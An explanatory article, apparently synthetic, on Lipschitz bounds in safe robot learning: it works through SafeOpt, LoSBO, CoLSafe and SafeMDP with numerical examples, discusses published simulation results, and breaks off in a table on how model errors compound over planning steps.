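# Lipschitz bounds in safe robot learning, and why they fail in discrete and economic environments

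## What a Lipschitz bound is and why safe learning needs one

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system while never, or almost never, trying something that breaks a safety requirement. The problem arises when a machine improves by trial and error and a bad trial does damage. A typical case is tuning the controller of a flying robot. Engineers can try a new setting and keep it if the robot flies better, but some settings will make the robot crash, and the engineers don't know in advance which ones.

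Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial, guided by a numerical reward) doesn't solve this. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most such algorithms explore at random so that they eventually try every action, including those that crash the robot. He describes a more careful approach in which the robot at first only hovers. Once it has data from hovering, it flies slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and it flies fast only after it has learned about its surroundings. Each stage relies on what the robot has already done to predict what will happen when it does something new. A Lipschitz bound, a known limit on how fast a quantity can change, is the simplest assumption that supports such a prediction.

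In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues concede that a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning if each crash only spoils one experimental run. They focus on applications with stricter safety requirements, such as a robot that one crash would destroy, or a patient whose treatment settings an algorithm adjusts. These requirements apply from the first trial, so engineers can't use practice runs to tune the algorithm.

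Let x be something the learner can choose, such as a controller setting, an action, or a place to go. The safety function f assigns each x a number, and x is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The difference f(x) − h is the margin. The function f is unknown, and the learner can only measure f(x) by trying x, usually with some noise.

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) simulate a rover on real Martian terrain. Their safety function is minus the tangent of the ground's slope angle, and their threshold h is about −0.55, which corresponds to a slope of 29 degrees. Ground sloping at 20 degrees has a safety value of about −0.36 and therefore a margin of 0.19.

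The rover also needs somewhere safe to start, because the learner cannot certify any state before its first measurement. Murali and colleagues therefore assume a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe before learning starts. For the flying robot, the safe seed is hovering.

### The inequality

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of points x and y,

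|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

Here d is the metric, the rule that gives the distance between two points. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. On a graph, a straight line joining any two points of the curve is never steeper than L. The curve can still have corners. For example, the absolute value |x| has a sharp corner at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1. No L works for the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, even though it has no corners, because the curve becomes infinitely steep as it approaches zero.

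Suppose someone drills a hole in a frozen pond, finds 16 centimetres of ice, and wants at least 10 underfoot, which leaves a margin of 6 centimetres. If the thickness never changes by more than 1 centimetre per metre, the ice 4 metres from the hole is at least 12 centimetres thick, and the walker can go up to 6 metres in any direction before drilling again. That distance, the margin divided by L, is the certified radius. But if the thickness can actually change by 3 centimetres per metre, the ice 5 metres away could be 1 centimetre thick. A walker who went there would have reasoned correctly from a value of L that was too low.

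L has units, which here are centimetres of ice per metre of pond. If the walker counts distance in paces of 75 centimetres, L becomes 0.75 centimetres per pace, though the pond is the same.

A function's Lipschitz constant also depends on the metric used to measure distance between inputs. The function that adds two coordinates has a constant of 1 if distance is the sum of the changes in each coordinate (the 1-norm), and √2 if it is straight-line distance. When the coordinates are two controller settings, such as a gain and a delay in milliseconds, someone has to decide how many milliseconds count as the same distance as one unit of gain. The constant depends on that decision, so nobody can reuse a value of L in another problem without also reusing the metric. Murali and colleagues use L = 0.08 both on a grid of randomly generated safety values and on the Martian terrain, and they do not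 derive it for either.

### Why some prior assumption is unavoidable

Suppose a learner has tried a thousand settings and found them all safe, and x is a setting it has not tried. If f may be any function, some choices of f that match all thousand measurements are safe at x and others are unsafe there. The data are the same either way, so no analysis of them can determine whether x is safe. A million more trials at other settings would not help, and neither would perfectly precise instruments. The same holds for every other untried setting, so a learner that must guarantee safety can never try anything outside its seed.

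*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls safety without prior knowledge of the safety function "an impossible task", and gives a discontinuous function as the example. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about controllers, noting that in a discontinuous system a slight change of controller can produce drastically different behaviour. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes safe learning without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe.

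The learner needs a limit on how steeply f can change, and continuity alone doesn't provide one. A continuous function can dip below the threshold and come back up between two tested points, however close together they are. A Lipschitz constant L provides the limit, so after a test at x, f(y) must be at least f(x) − L · d(x, y). If this lower bound is at least h, y is safe under the Lipschitz assumption, and the learner can go there.

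Safe learning can rely on kinds of prior knowledge besides a Lipschitz bound. Berkenkamp mentions human supervision, or a backup strategy that works from every state, but objects that such approaches often solve the problem by assumption. That seems fair, though the same objection could be made to anyone who simply assumes a value of L. Vignola and colleagues assume that the true system lies within a known distance of a prior model, and that at least one policy is safe for every system in that range. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) covers 18 algorithms and sorts them by whether they assume a Lipschitz bound, use a statistical lower bound on safety, or train a classifier to recognise safe points. The first open question it lists is how to estimate an unknown Lipschitz constant.

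### What exactly is Lipschitz

Papers in this field often assume "Lipschitz continuity" without much emphasis on which function has this property. It may be the safety function, the system dynamics, or the controller, and these are different assumptions.

The most direct version places the Lipschitz bound on the safety function. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) does this and claims that the constant is known in many cases even though the function is not. In *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023), the points x are controller parameters, and several safety functions must all stay above zero. A single L covers them all, so it must be at least as large as the largest individual constant.

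A Lipschitz bound on a robot's dynamics, or how it moves, limits how far apart the next states can be when the present states and actions are close. This bound alone doesn't determine which states are dangerous. A bound on the controller limits how sharply the chosen action changes from one state to a nearby one. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) uses this second kind of bound. To extend it to controllers that choose actions at random, the paper measures the distance between two probability distributions over actions. Designers can build a controller that respects a given limit, but they can't control how the ground on Mars affects a rover's motion.

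Berkenkamp and colleagues use several of these bounds together, and their calculation shows how the constants combine. Take two states that are one unit apart in the 1-norm. If the controller has constant L_π, the actions it chooses in those states differ by at most L_π, so state and action together differ by at most 1 + L_π. The dynamics, with constant L_dyn, can stretch this difference to L_dyn(1 + L_π) in the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues judge safety with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that has to fall at every step for the system to settle down. If this function has constant L_v, then its change over one step has a Lipschitz constant of at most

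L_v · L_dyn · (1 + L_π) + L_v.

With L_v = 1, L_dyn = 2 and L_π = 3, this comes to 9. Doubling all three inputs to be safe raises it to 58, more than six times as large, so moderate caution in each input can make the combined value extremely conservative.

### Two models that the field relies on

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of states, actions and transitions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. On the rover's map, for example, the states are the cells of a grid, and the actions are to stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Murali and colleagues assume that the result of each move is known but the safety values of the cells are not. An MDP also limits where the rover can measure next, because it has to drive to a cell and needs a way out afterwards. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, takes this limit into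 account. Adding a safety requirement gives a constrained MDP, but authors disagree about what the constraint should be. Murali and colleagues require every visited state to meet the threshold. Vignola and colleagues instead limit the expected total cost of an episode, so a single run may exceed the limit as long as the average does not.

A Gaussian process, or GP, is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a formula for how strongly the values at x and y vary together. Suppose the model's initial prediction is zero everywhere, and the learner then measures the value m at a point x₀, with noise of variance σ². The new prediction at x is

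m · k(x, x₀) / (k(x₀, x₀) + σ²).

With a typical kernel k, the prediction near x₀ follows the measurement. Far from x₀, k is nearly zero, so the prediction returns to zero and the uncertainty returns to its starting level. Algorithms such as SafeOpt combine this kind of estimate with a Lipschitz bound.

Safety guarantees based on GPs also require prior knowledge. To turn the model's uncertainty into a guarantee, the usual theory needs an upper bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel generates. This norm measures how complex f is relative to the chosen kernel. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a bound from realistic assumptions in non-trivial cases. They prefer to base safety on L, which an engineer can at least interpret as a rate of change.

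### Large enough and small enough

In practice, someone supplies the learner with a bound, which must be both valid and usable. It is valid if it is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. If it is smaller, the guarantee no longer holds, as happened with the walker on the pond. It is usable if it is small enough for the learner to certify at least one point it has not tried. An engineer can always make a bound valid by raising it enough, but every increase shrinks the certified radius.

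Fiedler and colleagues measured both kinds of failure, though for the RKHS norm rather than L. They ran SafeOpt on artificial functions whose true norm was 10. When they supplied a value of 2.5 on one function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs broke the safety requirement, compared with none when they supplied the correct value. Over a set of 100 functions, supplying 20, twice the true norm, led to no unsafe runs, but 68% of runs never got started, compared with 30% when they used the exact norm.

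The Lipschitz constant L also has the drawback of applying to the whole domain. One cliff in a corner of the map sets L for the flat plain too, so the rover must cross the plain as if a cliff might lie anywhere on it. Murali and colleagues suggest local constants, one for each region, as future work.

Sometimes no valid Lipschitz bound is small enough to certify a new point. In the pond example, the margin is 6 centimetres and the true constant is 1 centimetre per metre. If the walker can stand only at marked spots 10 metres apart, certifying the next mark requires a bound of at most 0.6 centimetres per metre, but a valid bound must be at least 1. A cleverer algorithm could not close this gap, though thicker ice or closer marks would help. The difficulty is milder if the walker can stand anywhere, because with exact measurements and a positive margin, any finite bound certifies some ice around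 the hole, though perhaps only a few centimetres.

A learner could try to estimate L from data, and Murali and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate this way than an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues object to proposals of this sort because the estimate requires trials, and under a strict safety requirement those trials must already be safe. The estimate can also be too low, which is unsafe. Without noise, the steepest slope between any two tested points cannot exceed the true constant, so a learner that uses the steepest slope seen so far as its bound can only err by setting the bound too low.

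## How a bound certifies an action nobody has tried

Even with a valid Lipschitz constant, the learner must work out from noisy measurements which untried settings the bound makes safe, and which of those to try next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a procedure for this called SafeOpt, which most later work in the area modifies. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of a process in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial.

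One application of SafeOpt was therapy for people with spinal cord injuries. Physicians implant an array of electrodes and then choose among many stimulation patterns without knowing in advance which will help and which will cause pain. SafeOpt uses a single function f to measure both how good a pattern is and whether it is safe, so it looks for the pattern with the highest f while never trying one with f below the safety threshold h.

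### One round of SafeOpt

Take a controller with one dial, marked 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The threshold is h = 0, the bound is L = 2, and the safe seed contains only the setting 0.

Each round begins with confidence intervals. The Gaussian process supplies a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, and SafeOpt forms the interval

μ(x) ± √β · σ(x),

where β controls how cautious the interval is. SafeOpt keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with the intervals from earlier rounds, so an interval can narrow but never widen. Call its lower end ℓ(x) and its upper end u(x). Suppose that after a few readings at 0, the interval there runs from 0.3 to 0.9.

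SafeOpt then updates the safe set. A setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the same calculation as in the frozen pond example, but it uses the lower end of the interval instead of an exact thickness. At setting 0 the lower end is 0.3, so the bound certifies every setting within 0.3/2 = 0.15 of 0. That adds the setting 0.1 but not 0.2.

SafeOpt considers only two kinds of safe setting for a trial, expanders and maximisers. An expander is a setting where a good result could enlarge the safe set. The algorithm finds expanders by repeating the calculation with the upper end u(x). If the true value at 0 were 0.9, the bound would certify everything within 0.45, including 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so 0 is an expander. A maximiser is a setting that could still be the best, because its upper end is at least as high as every lower end in the safe set. A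 setting whose upper end was 0.25 would not be a maximiser, because the value at 0 is at least 0.3.

SafeOpt next tries whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval. If the interval at 0.1 runs from 0.2 to 1.1, it is wider than the one at 0, so SafeOpt tries 0.1. If the result narrows that interval to between 0.5 and 0.7, the bound certifies everything within 0.25 of 0.1, so 0.2 and 0.3 enter the safe set although nobody has tried either.

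Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes within a chosen tolerance ε of the best *reachable* setting. If 0.5 and 0.6 are unsafe, for example, SafeOpt cannot reach an excellent setting at 0.8 from the seed at 0. Every setting below 0.5 is further from 0.8 than from 0.5, so any calculation that certified 0.8 would also certify 0.5, which is unsafe.

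### How wide the intervals have to be

The proof holds only if the intervals really contain f, and that depends on β. The original theorem uses

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ),

where B comes from the assumed bound on the RKHS norm, γ measures how much t readings can reveal about f, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term alone is about 29,000 in the first round. The interval would then stretch about 171 standard deviations to each side of the prediction, and a learner with intervals like that would have great trouble certifying anything.

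Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually an interval of 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, which discards the safety proof. To test the effect, they generated 100 random functions and 10,000 simulated data sets for each, then checked whether a band of 2 standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though the number varied widely between functions.

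They also built a version with a proper interval, Real-β-SafeOpt. It uses a newer formula that sets the number of standard deviations to the bound on the RKHS norm plus a term computed from the tested points, the noise level and δ. The intervals are narrow enough to use, but someone still has to supply the norm bound.

### Safety from L alone

Fiedler and colleagues' other proposal changes one line of SafeOpt. In Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, the Gaussian process has no say in which settings count as safe. The user supplies L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds in either direction. After a trial at x with reading y, LoSBO adds to the safe set every point within the certified radius

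r = (y − E − h) / L.

The proof takes three lines:

1. The noise is at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E.
2. The function cannot fall faster than L, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′).
3. If d(x, x′) ≤ (y − E − h)/L, the last expression is at least h, so x′ is safe.

The learner only tries points from the seed or from one of these certified regions, so every trial in the run is safe. If L and E are valid, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

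LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe points. A badly fitted model can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one, so an engineer can safely adjust β halfway through a run. Doing this in ordinary SafeOpt would be dangerous, because its safety guarantee depends on β.

LoSBO makes a stricter assumption about noise than the GP versions do. Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, so no bound E is valid for it, whereas the GP versions can handle it. LoSBO also treats each reading separately, so ten readings at the same setting don't shrink E, though the learner does benefit from the highest of them.

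Noise can also push the reading of a safe setting below the threshold h if its true value is only just above h, and in a laboratory this might trigger an emergency stop. To prevent this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest making E twice the noise bound. The rule then certifies only settings whose true value is at least one noise bound above h, so their readings cannot fall below h.

The same proof works if L · d is replaced by any known increasing function of distance that starts at zero. This would allow functions such as √x, which has no L but whose values never differ by more than the square root of the distance between the inputs. The user would still have to know which function of distance to use.

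### What a larger L costs

Let h = 0, y = 0.6 and E = 0.1. The margin after subtracting the noise is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.25 if L = 2 and 0.025 if L = 20.

With one dial, the learner needs about ten times as many trials to cover the same range. With three dials, it needs about a thousand times as many. If the distance between two settings is the largest change in any one dial, each trial certifies a box whose half-width is the certified radius. A cube with sides of length 1 holds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes of half-width 0.25, but 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 boxes of half-width 0.025. The number of trials grows as L to the power of the number of dials, so with six dials a tenfold increase in L multiplies it by a million.

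Even these counts are too low. The centres of neighbouring boxes are two radii apart, but the learner can move only to a point inside a box it has already certified, so it needs stops in between. The counts also assume that every reading is 0.6, but the margin shrinks near the edge of the safe region, and so do the steps.

Suppose f falls steadily towards the threshold at a slope of 1, and measurements are exact. With L = 1, the first test certifies every action up to the threshold. With L = 2, each step covers half the remaining distance, and the learner needs 4 steps to bring its margin below a tenth of its starting value. With L = 20, each step covers a twentieth of the remaining distance, and the same progress takes 45 steps.

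Setting L too low can lead the learner to try unsafe settings. Suppose the true constant is 20 and the user supplies 2. After the reading of 0.6, the learner treats everything within 0.25 as safe, but only settings within 0.025 are guaranteed to be. At a distance of 0.25, the true value could be as low as 0.5 − 20 × 0.25 = −4.5. With three dials, the provably safe region is a thousandth the size of the region the learner treats as safe. LoSBO does not check for this error. Two readings that differ by more than L · d + 2E would reveal it, but only after the learner had made both trials.

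Suppose the true constant is 2 but the user supplies 20, on a dial with marks 0.1 apart. The certified radius of 0.025 doesn't reach the next mark, so the learner never leaves its seed. Finer marks would let it move, but with three dials, a grid with marks every 0.025 has 68,921 points.

### Why prefer L to an RKHS norm?

Fiedler and colleagues' main complaint about the RKHS norm is that nobody knows how to bound it from ordinary engineering knowledge. For many kernels, the norm behaves like an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps with intuition but doesn't give a number. Other formulas do give numbers, but they need exact values of f, which the learner doesn't have. They also give lower bounds on the norm in general, while safety requires an upper bound.

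The norm also depends on the kernel. In one experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt the true norm but a length scale four times too long, which is suited to functions that vary more slowly than f. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but also 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even a user who knew the norm would still need the right kernel. A Lipschitz constant depends on the metric but not on a kernel.

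LoSBO needs fewer assumptions about f than the original SafeOpt, which requires L as well as the kernel and the norm bound, but L may still be hard to get. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticizes SafeOpt for requiring L, because safety then depends on one more setting that users typically don't know. The assumptions about the kernel do imply some Lipschitz constant, but according to the paper, this worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set cannot grow. The paper instead certifies points with the GP's own intervals, which can adapt to how smooth f turns out to be in each region, whereas L is the same everywhere.

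Fiedler and colleagues accept part of this, but reply that any numerical assumption made in advance will stop exploration if it is too conservative. The remaining dispute is whether an engineer can specify a reasonable L for a given machine, which has to be settled separately for each one.

### The 2024 simulations

To compare the variants, Fiedler and colleagues drew 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, and ran every algorithm 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value, so part of the range was unsafe. Final performance measures how far the algorithm's best guess gets from the threshold (0%) towards the function's true maximum (100%). The figures come from the version published in September 2024 and match the earlier preprint.

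| Variant | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
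| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The rule of thumb looks tolerable on average, but a user has only one function and doesn't know whether it is a mild one or the one on which more than a quarter of runs went wrong. LoSBO was safe, almost always started exploring, and found the best settings.

However, LoSBO's zero in the first column follows from the three-line proof whenever L and E are valid, so it is not really an experimental finding. Its informative figures are the last two, which depend on how good its L was.

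LoSBO's Lipschitz bound, L, was very good because the experimenters took the true function's steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10%. No real user can do this, because a user who could evaluate the true function everywhere wouldn't need safe exploration. The comparison was also uneven. The experimenters tested Real-β-SafeOpt with norm bounds that were four times too small and twice too large, but they never gave LoSBO an L that was more than slightly too high. They did give LoSBO wrong kernels and length scales, but its safety doesn't depend on those. A test with L halved or doubled would have been more useful.

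The choice of seeds also made the task easier. According to the appendix, each run's seed was a random point in the safe interval around the function's highest peak, so a continuous safe path to the best setting always existed. A random point in that interval already has a fairly high value, which probably explains how Real-β-SafeOpt could score 76.69% when two thirds of its runs never started.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that LoSBO explores well when L is nearly exact, but it doesn't show what happens when an engineer has to guess L. The follow-up by Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, presents the same results to control engineers and adds that L could come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. It lists a controller for a car, several simultaneous safety constraints and high-dimensional problems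 as work in progress. A later section covers the car and the sources of L.

### Safe, but will it explore?

SafeOpt has been proven to eventually find the best reachable setting, provided that the kernel is suitable. LoSBO has no such proof, because its safe set doesn't depend on the GP's intervals. SafeOpt's proof relies on that dependence to show that narrowing an interval eventually either certifies a new setting or shows that no new one is reachable.

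Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, though they saw none in their experiments. LoSBO still uses the GP to choose expanders. If the GP is overconfident and puts the upper end of its interval below the true value at some point, that point can be excluded from the expanders, even though another measurement there would have certified more settings as safe. The learner stays safe but misses the better settings beyond. Adjusting β is harmless in LoSBO and may restart exploration, but someone has to notice that the learner is stuck.

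SafeOpt and LoSBO are also hard to use in many dimensions, because they search for expanders by checking a list of candidate settings, so engineers have to lay a grid over any continuous range. Fiedler and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about three dimensions. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, uses neither expanders nor a grid. The Lipschitz safe set is a collection of balls around the tested points, so the algorithm searches each ball for the point with the highest optimistic prediction and tries the best one it finds.

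On one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The experimenters then ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions, again taking L from the function itself, and compared it only with random search. Removing the grid saves computing time but doesn't enlarge the balls, so if L is large, the learner still needs an enormous number of trials to cover a ten-dimensional space.

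### A cheaper model that needs L twice

Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a point as a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ, called the bandwidth. A simple implementation takes time proportional to the number of readings, and with some preparation the time for a single parameter grows only logarithmically. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, otherwise follows the steps of SafeOpt.

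The error of this estimate has two parts. The first arises because the readings are taken at nearby points, all within λ of the point being estimated, where the true values can differ from its value by at most Lλ. The second is the averaged noise, which shrinks as readings accumulate nearby. Unlike LoSBO, CoLSafe doesn't need a hard limit on the noise, so its guarantee holds with high probability instead of always.

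L appears in the error of the estimate and again when the algorithm extends safety to untried points. If the noise part of the error is e, the certified radius comes to

(μ − e − h)/L − λ.

With μ = 0.6, e = 0.1, h = 0 and λ = 0.1, the radius is 0.15 for L = 2. For L = 20 it is negative, so the algorithm certifies nothing beyond the tested point. The engineer could choose a bandwidth below 0.025, but then each average would include only readings from a tiny neighbourhood, and the learner would need many more readings to reduce the noise.

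The paper's test used a simulated Franka robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The algorithms adjusted two numbers in a standard controller, starting from values that came from an imperfect model of the arm. After 410 episodes, CoLSafe and SafeOpt had explored similar safe regions, but CoLSafe had used much less computation. Because the algorithms adjusted only two numbers, the test gives little evidence of how CoLSafe would perform with a large L in many dimensions.

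### The robotics versions that leave L out

Many of the SafeOpt variants that roboticists use don't require L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes controllers for flying robots, counts a setting as safe if the lower end of that setting's GP interval is above the threshold. To find expanders without L, the algorithm updates the GP with a made-up reading, as if a trial at x had returned the upper end of the interval there, and checks whether any new setting would become safe.

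*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives the practical reason for certifying by the GP alone. Accurate Lipschitz constants can be hard to compute in real applications, and an inaccurate one distorts the safe set. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe region and then looks for the best setting, and it too has a version that uses only the GP to certify safety. So does *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), where f is a cost and a setting is safe if the upper end of its interval stays below a limit.

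Some methods combine the two. Sui and colleagues noted that SafeOpt could also accept any setting whose own confidence interval lies above the threshold. The later *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* starts from the GP's safe set and uses a known L to enlarge it. Using L also lets the algorithm concentrate its trials on expanders and ignore much of the region already known to be safe.

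Leaving L out doesn't remove the assumption that f changes gradually. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety functions, notes that common kernels already describe Lipschitz functions with high probability. The engineer still chooses a length scale, which sets how quickly f may vary in the model, and a width for the intervals. If the length scale is too long or the intervals are too narrow, the algorithm will certify unsafe settings, much as it would if L were too small.

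These versions have worked on real robots, and Fiedler and colleagues don't dispute that. But they think SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously without enforcing a hard safety limit.

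## Staying safe over many steps

An engineer tuning a controller can try any certified setting next, but a moving robot has to travel to its next measurement, and each action changes which places it can reach afterwards. Suppose a rover drives safely down into a crater with a level floor. Every spot on the floor is safe, but the rover can't climb back out. A certified radius doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far the safety value can fall between two places.

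The crater floor lacks returnability, meaning that no safe route leads from it back to the states already known to be safe.

### A way in and a way out

Turchetta and colleagues built returnability into SafeMDP. Their algorithm works on a finite set of states and assumes the result of every move is known, so only the safety value of each state is unknown. The robot may visit a new state if the state is certified safe, one action leads there from the current safe set, and a path of certified states leads back.

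A rover starts at A, its safe seed. It can drive from A to B and back, but the way from B to C is a ledge that it can only drive down, and the only way home from C is through D. Suppose B and C are certified and D is not. The rover can go to B and take a measurement, but it may not go on to C, although C is safe, because D is not certified. If the measurement at B also certifies D, C becomes returnable and the rover can go down the ledge.

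SafeMDP finds the returnable states by working backwards. It starts with the current safe set, adds every certified state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The way back can therefore be long and pass through states the rover has never visited.

The seed has to satisfy the same conditions, so the robot must be able to move safely between any two states in the seed without leaving it. A single state is enough if the robot can stay there.

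As in SafeOpt, the algorithm picks the most uncertain state among those that might enlarge the safe set, but it must then plan the shortest safe path there, which can be long because the choice of target ignores distance. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the robot never enters an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has certified every state it could safely reach, up to a tolerance ε. The proof requires valid bounds on the safety function's Lipschitz constant, L, and its RKHS norm.

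### The simulated Mars rover

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from Mars with a resolution of 1 metre. They chose an area of 120 by 70 metres, or 8,400 squares, in which a rover could move up, down, left or right from each square. The area had a hill in one corner that the rover could not climb and a crater in another that it could not leave.

The rover they considered can climb a slope of at most 30 degrees. They set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, so a move counted as safe if it gained no more than about 47 centimetres of height per metre of horizontal distance, compared with the rover's real limit of about 58 centimetres. Safety depends on the direction of travel, since the same slope can be safe to descend and unsafe to climb. They therefore added an extra state for each action, which lets the algorithm treat the safety of a move as the safety of a state.

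In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. The comparison runs each left something out:

- Without returnability, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it drove over the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.
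- With random moves, it explored for a while and then attempted an unsafe one.

This is good evidence that a moving robot needs both a safety threshold and a way back. Turchetta and colleagues used the GP's confidence intervals to decide which moves were safe and the Lipschitz constant L only to choose the expanders, so their results don't support the Lipschitz bound as a safety device.

A rough calculation suggests why L would have been hard to use here. On level ground the margin is 0.47, so even with exact measurements, a bound above 0.47 per metre can't be used to certify any point a metre away as safe. Using a bound that low means assuming that the ground never goes from level to a 25-degree slope within one metre, and a single large rock could violate that assumption.

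Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which puts the lower end of the GP's interval about 1.4 standard deviations below the prediction. A normally distributed value falls below that about 8% of the time, so the 5 degrees of slack in the threshold may also have helped keep the rover safe. They also write that, at this grid resolution, they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A rover on unmapped ground would need those settings before its first move.

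### When the robot doesn't know where an action leads

In SafeMDP, the robot knows where its actions lead and learns the safety values. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019), the robot doesn't know where its actions lead and has no safety function. A state is safe if the robot can be sure of getting back from it to the seed.

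The Lipschitz assumption now applies to the dynamics. If the robot takes the same action from two states, the resulting states are at most L_s times as far apart as the starting ones. If it takes two different actions from the same state, the results are at most L_a times as far apart as the actions. So once the robot has seen action a′ take it from s′ to s″, it knows that action a from state s ends within

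L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

of s″. Each observed move gives one such ball, and the true result lies where all the balls overlap. If the whole overlap lies inside the safe set for some action, s joins the safe set.

One of the two simulated worlds is a line with firm ground between −3 and 3. Beyond that is mud, which gets deeper further out, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move at all. The robot can jump up to 12 units, but mud shortens the jump. Here L_s is 3. For example, suppose two robots are in the mud, one a unit further out than the other, and both try to jump 12 units back toward the center. The deeper mud shortens the outer robot's jump by 2 more units, so they land 3 units apart.

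The seed is the firm ground. Suppose the robot has jumped back by 3 from position 3 and landed on 0. With L_s = 3, the same jump from the untried position 4 must land within 3 × 1 = 3 of 0. Everything in that range is firm ground, so 4 is safe. (The jump would actually land on 1.5.) A user who supplied L_s = 6 instead could use this observation to certify positions only up to position 3.5.

A robot that explored this world at random got stuck after a few jumps. Methods that took only certified actions did not get stuck. Of these, the method that Bıyık and colleagues propose enlarged the safe set most efficiently. It picks the action expected to remove the most uncertainty per step.

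The second world is a shallow valley between two hilltops. Beyond each hilltop the ground slopes down more and more steeply, so no single L_s is valid everywhere. Bıyık and colleagues used 1.4. By their formula, the true constant over the range they simulated is about 1.32, so their bound was valid there but only slightly above the true value. Choosing it required knowing the shape of the ground. None of the methods certified the whole safe region within 600 actions.

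Unlike a GP's guarantee, this method's guarantee holds with certainty, provided that both constants are valid and the world is deterministic. The user must supply the constants. Bıyık and colleagues note that the algorithm could learn them as it runs, but would then lose the guarantee. The method is also slow. The muddy line alone needed 101 states and 121 actions at the start, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

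### How a small error grows

A robot that plans ten steps ahead relies on its model ten times. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most ε, and the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state. Suppose also that the real robot and the model start in the same state and receive the same actions.

After one step they are at most ε apart. In the second step, the dynamics can stretch that gap to L · ε, and the model adds a new error of up to ε. In general, if e_k is the gap after k steps,

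e_(k+1) ≤ L · e_k + ε.

Applying this n times gives

e_n ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

The factor in brackets depends heavily on L:

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 16 | 57 |
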